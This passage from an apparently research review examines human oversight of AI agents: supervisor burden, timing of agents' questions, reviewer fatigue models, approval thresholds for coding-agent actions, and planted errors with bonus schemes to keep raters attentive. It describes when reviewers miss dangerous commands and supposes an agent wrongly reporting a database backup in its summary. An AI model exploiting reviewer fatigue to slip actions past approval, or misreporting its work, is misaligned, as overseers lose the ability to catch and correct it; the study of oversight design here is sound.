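Someone who has been doing other work needs time to understand what the agent is doing before they can help. Hoque and colleagues include this time in their definition of a supervisor's burden:

B = C × (L + I)

C is the number of takeovers, L is the time lost in switching to the robot and back, and I is the average number of actions the person performs per takeover. If switching took no time, the totals in the user study were 179 time steps for ThriftyDAgger and 234 for SafeDAgger. If each switch had taken 30 time steps, the totals would have been 416 and 897. The longer people take to switch, the more important it is to reduce the number of interruptions. The formula leaves out the effort of watching, so it understates how demanding HG-DAgger was.

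A supervisor can see at a glance that a ring is stuck on a peg. A request to change a database is harder to judge, because the supervisor may need to know what the user wanted, what the agent has already tried and the agent's reasons for the change. A supervisor who lacks this information has to look for it or approve the change on trust.

*Handoff Debt* (2026) measures the extra work caused by lost context when one coding agent takes over an interrupted task from another. Some of the new agents received only the code, while others also received notes or a record of the earlier work. In repeated tests with one model, the extra context cut the median number of steps the new agent took by 43–59%. It did less to increase the share of tasks solved. The new agents were all AI systems, so it is unknown how much the extra context would help people.

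*Understanding-First AI Engineering* (2026) describes three commercial customer-service systems that give a human colleague the conversation so far or an AI-written summary of it. For all three, it found no evidence of a check that the colleague had understood. A summary may also repeat the agent's own mistakes. If an agent wrongly concludes that it has backed up a database, it will probably include that error in its summary, and a supervisor who relies on the summary may approve deleting the database.

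Grouping questions also saves time. Suppose a supervisor needs three minutes to get back into a task and one minute to answer a question. Twelve questions asked separately take 48 minutes, but the same questions take 24 minutes in four groups of three, if each group is about a single task. While their questions are held, the agents have to wait, work on something else or continue on a guess.

### When language-model agents should ask

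If an agent continues on a guess, its supervisor's answer may come too late to use. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) removed important details from the instructions for 84 tasks and supplied them at different points in an agent's run. The table shows how often agents succeeded at least once in three attempts on one set of tasks that involved using software tools.

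| When the missing detail arrived | The goal was missing | The source of the data was missing |
|---|---|---|
| In the original instructions | 80% | 57% |
| 10% of the way through | 78% | 46% |
| 30% | 50% | 36% |
| 50% | 44% | 36% |
| 70% | 39% | 32% |
| 90% | 39% | 25% |
| Never | 40% | 33% |

Agents that learned the goal early did almost as well as those that had it from the start, but learning it 30% of the way through gave only a quarter of the benefit. Information about the data source lost its value more gradually, perhaps because agents could find some of it themselves. On a set of programming tasks, agents that learned about a missing rule 90% of the way through still succeeded 68% of the time, compared with 56% for those that never learned it. Some of these figures come from only a handful of tasks, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

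Gulati and colleagues also let three models decide for themselves when to ask a simulated user questions, in 100 sessions each. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, on average 43% of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, on average halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. Newer models have since replaced all three. The researchers call GPT-5.2 an "over-clarifier", which seems harsh because every task lacked some information, though its questions about goals did come late.

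These results support using both fixed and triggered questions. A routine check of the goal at the start interrupts the supervisor once and comes when the answer is most useful. An agent that waits until it is uncertain may have done much of the work before asking. Later questions about data or rules are harder to schedule, because the need for them depends on what the agent finds.

The best moment to ask also depends on who else needs the supervisor. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, model several agents that share one person. Each agent lacks a piece of information and can either search existing records for it or ask. Suppose the records contain the answer with probability p, and each search finds it with probability α if it is there. After k failed searches, the chance that the next one succeeds is

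q(k) = pα(1 − α)^k / (1 − p + p(1 − α)^k)

If p is 0.6 and α is 0.5, the first search has a 30% chance of success. The chance falls to 21% after one failure, 14% after two and 8% after three. At some point another search is no longer worth doing, and the agent should ask the supervisor.

An agent with other work to do may be better off asking sooner, because it can continue that work while the person answers, whereas searching for the answer would take up its own time. Whether an agent should ask can therefore change even if its uncertainty stays the same. The model also shows that no method of scoring each agent separately always gives the best order for answering questions, because answering one delays all the others.

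Across 864 synthetic cases, a policy that estimated how much the tasks in each pair would delay each other cut total costs by an average of 18–31% compared with three standard rules. It also had the lowest average cost when language-model agents carried out purchasing tasks. The model assigns a fixed cost to each interruption and assumes that the person always answers correctly, so it can't show what happens when too many questions make the answers worse.

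Studies with people support asking selectively, but few isolate the effect of timing. In a user study in *From Assumptions to Actions* (2026), people trusted an agent more when it chose when to communicate than when it never communicated. People whose agent communicated constantly complained that its questions disrupted their work.

*Human Tool* (2026) describes an agent that calls on people mainly for important choices instead of routine confirmations. People rated it more usable than an ordinary AI tool on both tasks in the study (71 points to 58, and 80 to 60). But the two systems also divided the whole task between person and AI differently, so the higher ratings can't be credited only to when the agent interrupts.

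*When Should Users Check?* (2025) compared confirmations scheduled partway through a task with a single check at the end, which it describes as the usual practice. It tested other strategies only in simulations. None of these three studies shows whether triggered questions work better than the same number of questions at fixed checkpoints.

### Allowing for a tired reviewer

Each question may also make a person less reliable on the next one. "Learning to defer" systems assign each case to either an AI or a human expert. In the simplest version, a case goes to the expert if the expert is more likely than the AI to be right. Most of these systems assume that the expert stays equally accurate throughout the day.

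Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, drop that assumption. Their system, FALCON, counts the cases it has already sent to the expert. It assumes that accuracy rises during a short warm-up and then falls. After the warm-up, accuracy on the nth case is

w(n) = base + (peak − base) / (1 + e^(k(n − m)))

Here m is the midpoint of the decline and k controls its steepness. One of their example experts starts at 90% accuracy, peaks at 100% and eventually sinks to 70%. In a session of 100 cases, with k = 0.1 and m = 37.5, this expert is about 96% accurate after 20 cases, 83% after 40 and 73% after 60. If the AI has an 85% chance of being right on a case, the simple rule would send that case to the expert after 20 cases but not after 40.

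FALCON also takes later cases into account. Sending an easy case to the expert now might help slightly, but it leaves them more tired when a hard case arrives. The system learns this trade-off by trial and error over many simulated sessions, with a penalty for sending the expert too many or too few cases.

On four sets of images, FALCON was 0.9 to 3.0 percentage points more accurate than the best competing method, averaged over different shares of cases sent to the expert. In separate tests, with systems trained for each pattern of fatigue, it led by 0.8 points when experts barely tired and by 5.0 points when they tired quickly.

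All these experts were simulated. Zhang and colleagues also used a fatigue curve from a study of mammogram reading, in which the share of cases that radiologists correctly recalled fell from 78% to 66% over 100 readings. FALCON still did best, but a program again supplied the answers. The system also treats easy and hard cases as equally tiring and allows no recovery during a session.

People tire in different ways. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) identifies nine people in an image-labelling project who had passed its attention checks but whose accuracy fell by more than 10 percentage points between the first and second halves of their sessions. The researchers chose these nine because of their decline, so the figure doesn't show how common such declines are. The paper also cites a study of 197 radiologists whose specificity, the share of healthy cases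 they correctly cleared, was 83% in the early morning and 72% in the late morning.

Their system therefore tracks the expert's recent accuracy and sends the expert fewer cases when it drops. It did better than ordinary deferral in tests with simulated experts, some of whom followed the accuracy curves of real annotators. To use it, a developer has to find out soon after each judgement whether the expert was right. That is difficult in most AI supervision, where the person's verdict is often the only one available.

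### When more review catches fewer errors

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, applies the idea of a tiring reviewer to approval requests from coding agents. An automated guard gives each proposed action a risk score and refers those above a threshold to a person. Turan assumes that the reviewer's reliability on the ℓth review, meaning the chance that they stop a dangerous action, is

r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

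The reviewer is perfectly reliable up to a capacity of C reviews. Each further review lowers reliability by 0.02, to a minimum of 0.2.

| Review number, with a capacity of 25 | Chance of stopping a dangerous action |
|---|---|
| 25 | 100% |
| 35 | 80% |
| 50 | 50% |
| 65 or later | 20% |

Turan ran the simulation on 125 actions, of which 83 needed approval or should have been blocked. The table compares referring the best share of actions with referring all of them.

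| Reviewer's capacity | Best share to refer | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Dangerous actions let through if all are referred |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

At a capacity of 25, a reviewer who sees every action lets through about 47 of the 83 dangerous ones. When the guard refers only 64% of the actions, about 35 dangerous ones get through, including those the guard allowed without review. Reviewing every action gives a worse result because routine actions use up the reviewer's most reliable judgements before some of the dangerous ones arrive.

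The order of the requests therefore matters as much as their number. If all 83 dangerous actions came first, the formula implies that the reviewer would miss only 37% of them, even if the reviewer then saw every safe one. A running agent's requests usually can't wait to be sorted. Sharing the work between reviewers would help more. If the dangerous actions were spread evenly, one reviewer who saw all 125 requests would miss about 52% of the dangerous ones, but two who saw half each would miss about 23%.

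The disadvantage of referring everything follows from the fatigue curve, which Turan assumed and did not measure on people. The simulation shows what would happen if reviewers tired this way, but not that they do, or that the best share to refer is anywhere near 64%. It also assumes that a fresh reviewer makes no mistakes, which is unrealistic, since Anthropic's testers stopped only about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session. And two-thirds of the simulated actions were dangerous, whereas most requests in ordinary use are routine.

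The prevalence effect is another reason to refer fewer routine actions, and it doesn't depend on fatigue. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions, of which 10 are dangerous. If a guard refers 80 of them, including 8 of the dangerous ones, 10% of the reviewer's queue is dangerous, compared with 1% if it refers everything.

If a reviewer missed dangerous actions as often as drivers missed hazards at those two rates in the road-hazard experiments, the reviewer would stop about 5 of the 8 dangerous actions in the short queue but only about 4 of the 10 in the long one. The difference is small, and spotting a hazard in a video is very different from judging a command. Still, the miss rates were measured in people, and they suggest that a guard can improve safety by sending a reviewer fewer routine requests, as long as it leaves out very few dangerous ones.

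## Planted errors, pay and working conditions

A planted error is a mistake that a developer puts into an AI's output to see whether the rater reviewing it notices. The share of planted errors that a rater catches measures how well the rater is checking. Planting errors also means that raters see errors more often, which should weaken the prevalence effect. If the developer pays for each planted error caught, raters can earn money by reading carefully even when the AI is almost always right.

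The idea of planting errors is older than AI supervision. In *One year later*, Schwaninger and Wales quote Broadbent's 1964 remark that people had often suggested mixing artificial signals with real ones to help radar monitors and factory inspectors. Airports have since done this on a large scale.

### Threat images in luggage

Many airports use threat image projection, software that adds a stored X-ray image of a bomb, gun or knife to the scan of a passenger's bag. It typically does this for 1–4% of bags. A screener who suspects a threat presses a button and learns at once whether the software planted it. If so, the screener checks the bag again without the added image. European Union rules require extra training for screeners who score below a threshold, and some airports reward or penalise staff for their scores.

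In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed 1.2 million planted threats shown to 728 screeners at one European airport over four years. They compared screeners' scores with the results of 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to get real prohibited items through in their bags. Screeners caught 79% of these items. Those who scored one standard deviation higher on planted threats had almost 50% higher odds of passing a covert test, equivalent to catching about 85% of the items rather than 79%.

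Scores on planted threats therefore predict detection of real items but overstate it, because screeners caught a larger share of the planted threats than of the real items.

The study can't show that planting threats makes people better at finding real ones, because every screener in it worked with planted threats. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) cites research that found better threat detection at airports that planted threats than at airports that didn't. Screeners also said the planted threats made the work more engaging. But airports that adopted the system early may have differed in other ways, and much of the performance data is secret.

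### How many errors to plant

Suppose a rater catches 80% of planted errors, and the developer wants to estimate this rate to within 10 percentage points, with 95% confidence. The number of planted errors needed is about

n = 1.96² × 0.8 × 0.2 / 0.1² ≈ 62

If 5% of the outputs a rater sees contain a planted error, it takes about 1,240 outputs to collect 62 planted errors. Collecting 62 real errors at an error rate of 1% would take about 6,200 outputs, and someone would have to find out which outputs were wrong.

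A developer who wants more detail needs many more planted errors. Estimating the rate to within 5 points takes about 246, and measuring a dozen kinds of error separately, each to within 10 points, takes 744 in total.

Ranking raters against each other also requires many planted errors. Buser and colleagues measured reliability, the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between people. A reliability of 0.7, enough for a rough comparison, required 93 planted threats per screener in the first half-year and 189 in the last. The number rose because average scores had risen and screeners differed less. Screeners may have become more skilled or more familiar with the images. A reliability of 0.9, advisable when a score affects someone's job, required 481 planted threats on average, but screeners saw only about 345 in half a year.

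### Whether planting helps people find real errors

Becker and colleagues tested planted targets with students who searched for a letter T among Ls. A T appeared in 10% of the ordinary displays. The researchers then added 50 displays to 250 ordinary ones. Each added display contained a T and was followed by feedback. With the extra displays added, students found more of the Ts in the ordinary ones, and false alarms remained very rare.

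In the next experiment, students looked for either a T or an O. When all the planted targets were the same letter, people got better at finding that letter but not the other. In an eye-tracking experiment, planted targets raised detection from 68% to 76%, although people looked at no more items than before. They looked first at shapes resembling the letter that the researchers had planted more often, which may explain why planting one letter didn't help people find the other.

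*Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) describes a similar result from Wolfe's group. Showing a water bottle in 44% of displays did not help people find a gun that appeared in 1%, although showing tools frequently did help them find a rare tool. Planting wrong dates in an AI's answers may therefore help raters spot wrong dates without helping them spot dangerous advice.

Planted displays made up between a sixth and a quarter of what Becker's students saw, compared with 1–4% at airports, so any benefit may be much smaller there.

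False alarms were rare in Becker's experiments partly because a T is easy to tell from an L. Chen and Howe used blurred discs that looked more like tumours. They compared having two people read every image with having one person read each image and using the time saved for extra images that always contained a target. The extra images raised the share with a target from 4% to 44%. People probably found more of the real targets, but false alarms nearly tripled, to about 20%, and d′ stayed about the same. Only 14 people did the initial reading, but the increase in false alarms was clear, and Chen and Howe advised against a clinical trial.

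The report's detection model gives the same trade-off. Suppose a rater with d′ = 2 reviews 10,000 outputs, of which 100 are wrong, and wants to be right as often as possible. If the developer adds enough planted errors to make up 5% of what the rater sees, the rater should lower the threshold for rejecting an output.

| | Real errors caught | Correct outputs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| No planted errors | 10 | 5 |
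| Planted errors in 5% of outputs | 35 | 86 |

Someone would then have to recheck 121 rejections to identify the 35 real errors.

### Paying for planted errors

Pay that depends only on accuracy becomes unaffordable as AI improves (see the section on checking reliable AI). Yin and colleagues avoid this by paying reviewers for finding planted errors.

1. For each task, the software plants an error with probability ρ. The employer knows the right answer to these tasks, but the rater can't tell which they are.
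2. The rater gets base pay for every task, plus a bonus b for each planted error they correct.
3. A rater who makes effort e catches an error with probability e, and the effort costs them e²/2. Their expected gain from each task, apart from base pay, is ρbe − e²/2.
4. A little more effort increases the expected bonus at a rate of ρb and the cost at a rate of e. The rater does best when the two are equal, at e = ρb.

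The rater's choice of effort doesn't depend on the AI's error rate. If ρ is 0.05 and b is 10, the rater chooses e = 0.5 whether the AI is wrong once in ten tasks or once in a million. The expected bonus is 0.05 × 10 × 0.5 = 0.25 per task. With ordinary pay per correct output, the same effort costs about 500 per task at an error rate of 0.001.

For other kinds of rater, the best effort satisfies

ρ × μ(b) × q′(e) = c′(e)

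Here μ(b) is how much the rater values the bonus, q′(e) is how much a little more effort raises the chance of catching an error, and c′(e) is how much that extra effort burdens the rater.

In the simple case, the expected bonus is e², whatever ρ is. An employer could therefore plant errors in 1% of tasks instead of 5%, offer a bonus of 50, and get the same effort for the same average pay. This would leave more time for real work, but pay would be less predictable. A rater with e = 0.5 would have a 61% chance of earning no bonus in 100 tasks, compared with 8% at the 5% rate. Raters who dislike risk would probably put in less effort, and the employer would need five times as many tasks to measure detection.

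### Combining the bonus with uncertainty

Yin and colleagues combine the payment scheme with uncertainty-based selection to estimate a quantity, such as the average label in a large collection, for as little money as possible.

1. A model predicts the label of every item. The chance that a person checks an item is proportional to the square root of the model's expected squared error on it, so an item with four times the expected squared error is twice as likely to go to a rater.
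2. The software plants errors in a share ρ of the selected items.
3. The estimate starts from the model's predictions and adds the raters' corrections, leaving out all the planted items.
4. Each correction counts for more than one, to make up for the items nobody checked, the items left out and the errors that raters missed. Its weight is 1 divided by the product of the chance of selection, 1 − ρ, and the chance that the rater catches an error.

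Suppose an item had a 5% chance of selection, ρ is 0.05, and raters catch half of all errors. A correction to that item then counts 1/(0.05 × 0.95 × 0.5), or about 42, times. Allowing for misses is better than weighting by selection alone, but it requires knowing how often raters catch real errors. If they catch half of the planted errors but only a quarter of the real ones, a developer who uses the planted rate will estimate half the true number of errors.

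For a fixed ρ and base pay of w₀ per task, the calculation also gives a best bonus of √w₀/ρ for every item, so the employer spends as much on bonuses as on base pay. If w₀ is 0.25 and ρ is 0.05, the best bonus is 10, as in the example above.

Yin and colleagues tested the method on a survey of Americans' views of the presidential candidates' messages after the 2020 election, and on data about proteins. It needed about 80% less money than other methods to reach the same precision on the survey, and about 70% less on the proteins. The raters were simulated, however, and responded to pay as the formula predicts, so the savings show what would happen if people behaved that way. The method still did better than the other methods in a further test where the simulated raters made only 25–75% of the predicted effort.

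*When Thinking Pays Off* reports a related experiment with 180 people, though without planted errors. Participants had five minutes to identify up to 30 distorted images, and could either accept an AI's answer or work out their own. One group could earn a bonus for every image they correctly identified themselves. Another could earn this bonus only on images where the AI had low confidence. The maximum pay was the same for everyone.

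| Bonus for working alone | AI answers accepted | Images identified correctly | Correct where people usually beat the AI | Images completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51% | 64.3% | 49.9% | 25.4 |
| On every image | 13% | 63.2% | 48.2% | 26.9 |
| Only when the AI was unsure | 20% | 65.3% | 57.3% | 23.6 |

Both bonuses clearly made people rely less on the AI. The evidence that they improved accuracy is weaker than the paper suggests. The paper reports the differences in accuracy as statistically significant, but its test statistics look far too large for groups of 60 people. Judging by the effect sizes, chance could easily explain the one-point gain in overall accuracy, and perhaps also the seven-point gain on images where people usually do better.

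The bonus on every image also gave participants a reason to game the system. Those offered it chose to work alone and then gave the AI's answer anyway at a rate of 45%, compared with 17% without a bonus. Some probably reached the same answer on their own, but others wrote that they did it for the money.

### Recognisable errors and false alarms

A rater could earn more by gaming a bonus for planted errors than by working as intended. If raters only have to accept or reject outputs, and a rejection counts as catching the error, then with ρ = 0.05 and b = 10, someone who rejected everything unread would earn a bonus of 0.50 per task, twice as much as the rater who works as intended. Yin and colleagues' model leaves out this strategy because its raters never reject a correct output. An employer could prevent it by including as many outputs known to be correct as planted errors and deducting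 10 for each correct one rejected, so that rejecting everything would earn no bonus on average.

Raters might also learn to recognise planted errors. If they think an ordinary-looking output has a 4% chance of containing one instead of 5%, their optimal effort on it falls from 0.5 to 0.4. If they could recognise every planted error at a glance, they would have no financial reason to read anything else, and the employer would see perfect scores while real errors went unchecked.

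Recognition of planted images seems to be a modest problem at airports. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025) had 83 screeners examine 600 planted images for *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*. About one in six looked artificial, for example because a bomb lay at an odd angle to everything else in the tray. Odd angles made threats easier to find, but removing them would have raised the overall miss rate only from 11.7% to 12.8%. Screeners interviewed for *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* also mentioned threats placed where they were so easy to find that no terrorist would have put them there.

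Errors planted in AI output could have giveaways, such as a false sentence in a slightly different style from the rest. Yin and colleagues recommend reusing real mistakes that the AI made and people corrected. These look natural, but people have already caught them all, so they exclude the errors that are hardest to see. They may also come from an older model with different weaknesses. Detection rates measured this way will probably be too high.

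Buser and colleagues warn that feedback can also mislead screeners. A screener who learns that a suspicious item isn't a planted threat may wrongly conclude that the bag is safe. A rater of AI output could make the same mistake, so developers should follow up suspicions about real outputs too. Becker and colleagues found that planted targets helped even without feedback, but they still recommend giving it, especially after a miss.

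Planted errors must also stay out of the training data. If they make up 5% of what raters see, and 1% of the AI's own outputs are wrong, 84% of the errors in the records are planted. A reward model trained on these records would learn about errors mostly from the planted ones, and every planted error that a rater missed would count as an approved answer. The developer should delete both the altered output and the verdict on it. A rater still has to judge the original output, just as airport screeners look at a bag a second time after a planted image is removed from its scan.

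### Breaks, batches and judging first

Breaks restored performance in Mackworth's clock experiments, and the evidence for them is better than for most other ways of keeping reviewers attentive. CASRA (2018), a Swiss research centre for security, describes a study in which airport screeners' detection fell after only ten minutes when they were busy. At the airport that Buser and colleagues studied, screeners usually moved to a different position after about 20 minutes. That schedule seems sensible, but their study didn't compare it with longer or shorter ones. Breaks probably won't do much about the prevalence effect, because it can appear early in a session.

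Mitchell and colleagues recommend that reviewers record their own judgement before they see the AI's, so that its answer can't sway them. The breast-screening study by Al-Bazzaz and colleagues gives this some support, because radiologists who saw an AI's scores missed some cancers they had found without the scores. A record of their first judgements would have preserved those findings. But the scores were useful overall, so the final decision should draw on both judgements. The method suits labels and yes-or-no questions but makes little sense for a long program, which the reviewer would have to write first.

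Batch review lets an agent finish a logical unit of work before a person reviews all the changes together. Mitchell and colleagues argue that this reduces fatigue and makes related changes easier to judge, but they cite no experiment that measures how many errors people catch this way. A reviewer might also approve one bad change along with nineteen good ones in a single click. Actions that can't be undone, such as deleting a database, still need approval before they happen.

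Review times are easy to record but hard to interpret. Besides a drop in review time, Mitchell and colleagues suggest looking for reviewers who spend no longer on complicated work than on simple work, or who stop asking for more information when the stakes rise. These are plausible warning signs, but a fast reviewer may just be experienced. The students who labelled tweets in Setswana sped up most while their agreement was still high. Reviewers who know software is timing them can also leave an output open and do something else. A developer could use suspicious times to decide when to plant more errors, since a missed error is more direct evidence of a problem.

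### Surveillance and friction

This monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance. Mitchell and colleagues warn that employers could collect data to support reviewers and then use it to evaluate their performance. That would be especially unfair with small samples, because a rater who catches 80% of errors in the long run has a 12% chance of catching six or fewer out of ten. Mitchell and colleagues suggest responding to missed planted errors with a break, a change of task or retraining. An employer could also report results only for whole teams, although a team average could hide one person who reads nothing.

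Closer checking also takes time and effort. In *When Thinking Pays Off*, people whose bonus depended on the AI's confidence completed fewer images than those with no bonus, and reported a higher mental load. An employer can pay raters for slower work, but people who use an agent for their own projects put in the extra time unpaid. Mitchell and colleagues cite early evidence that users may dislike systems designed to make them rely less on AI, which gives companies a commercial reason to leave such features out.

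Planting errors in a customer's own work would be harder still to justify, because a missed error could end up in a finished program. A coding agent could instead occasionally show users a fake request to run a dangerous command, which it would never run even if they approved it. Users would still have to know in advance that some requests were tests, and each test would interrupt them again.
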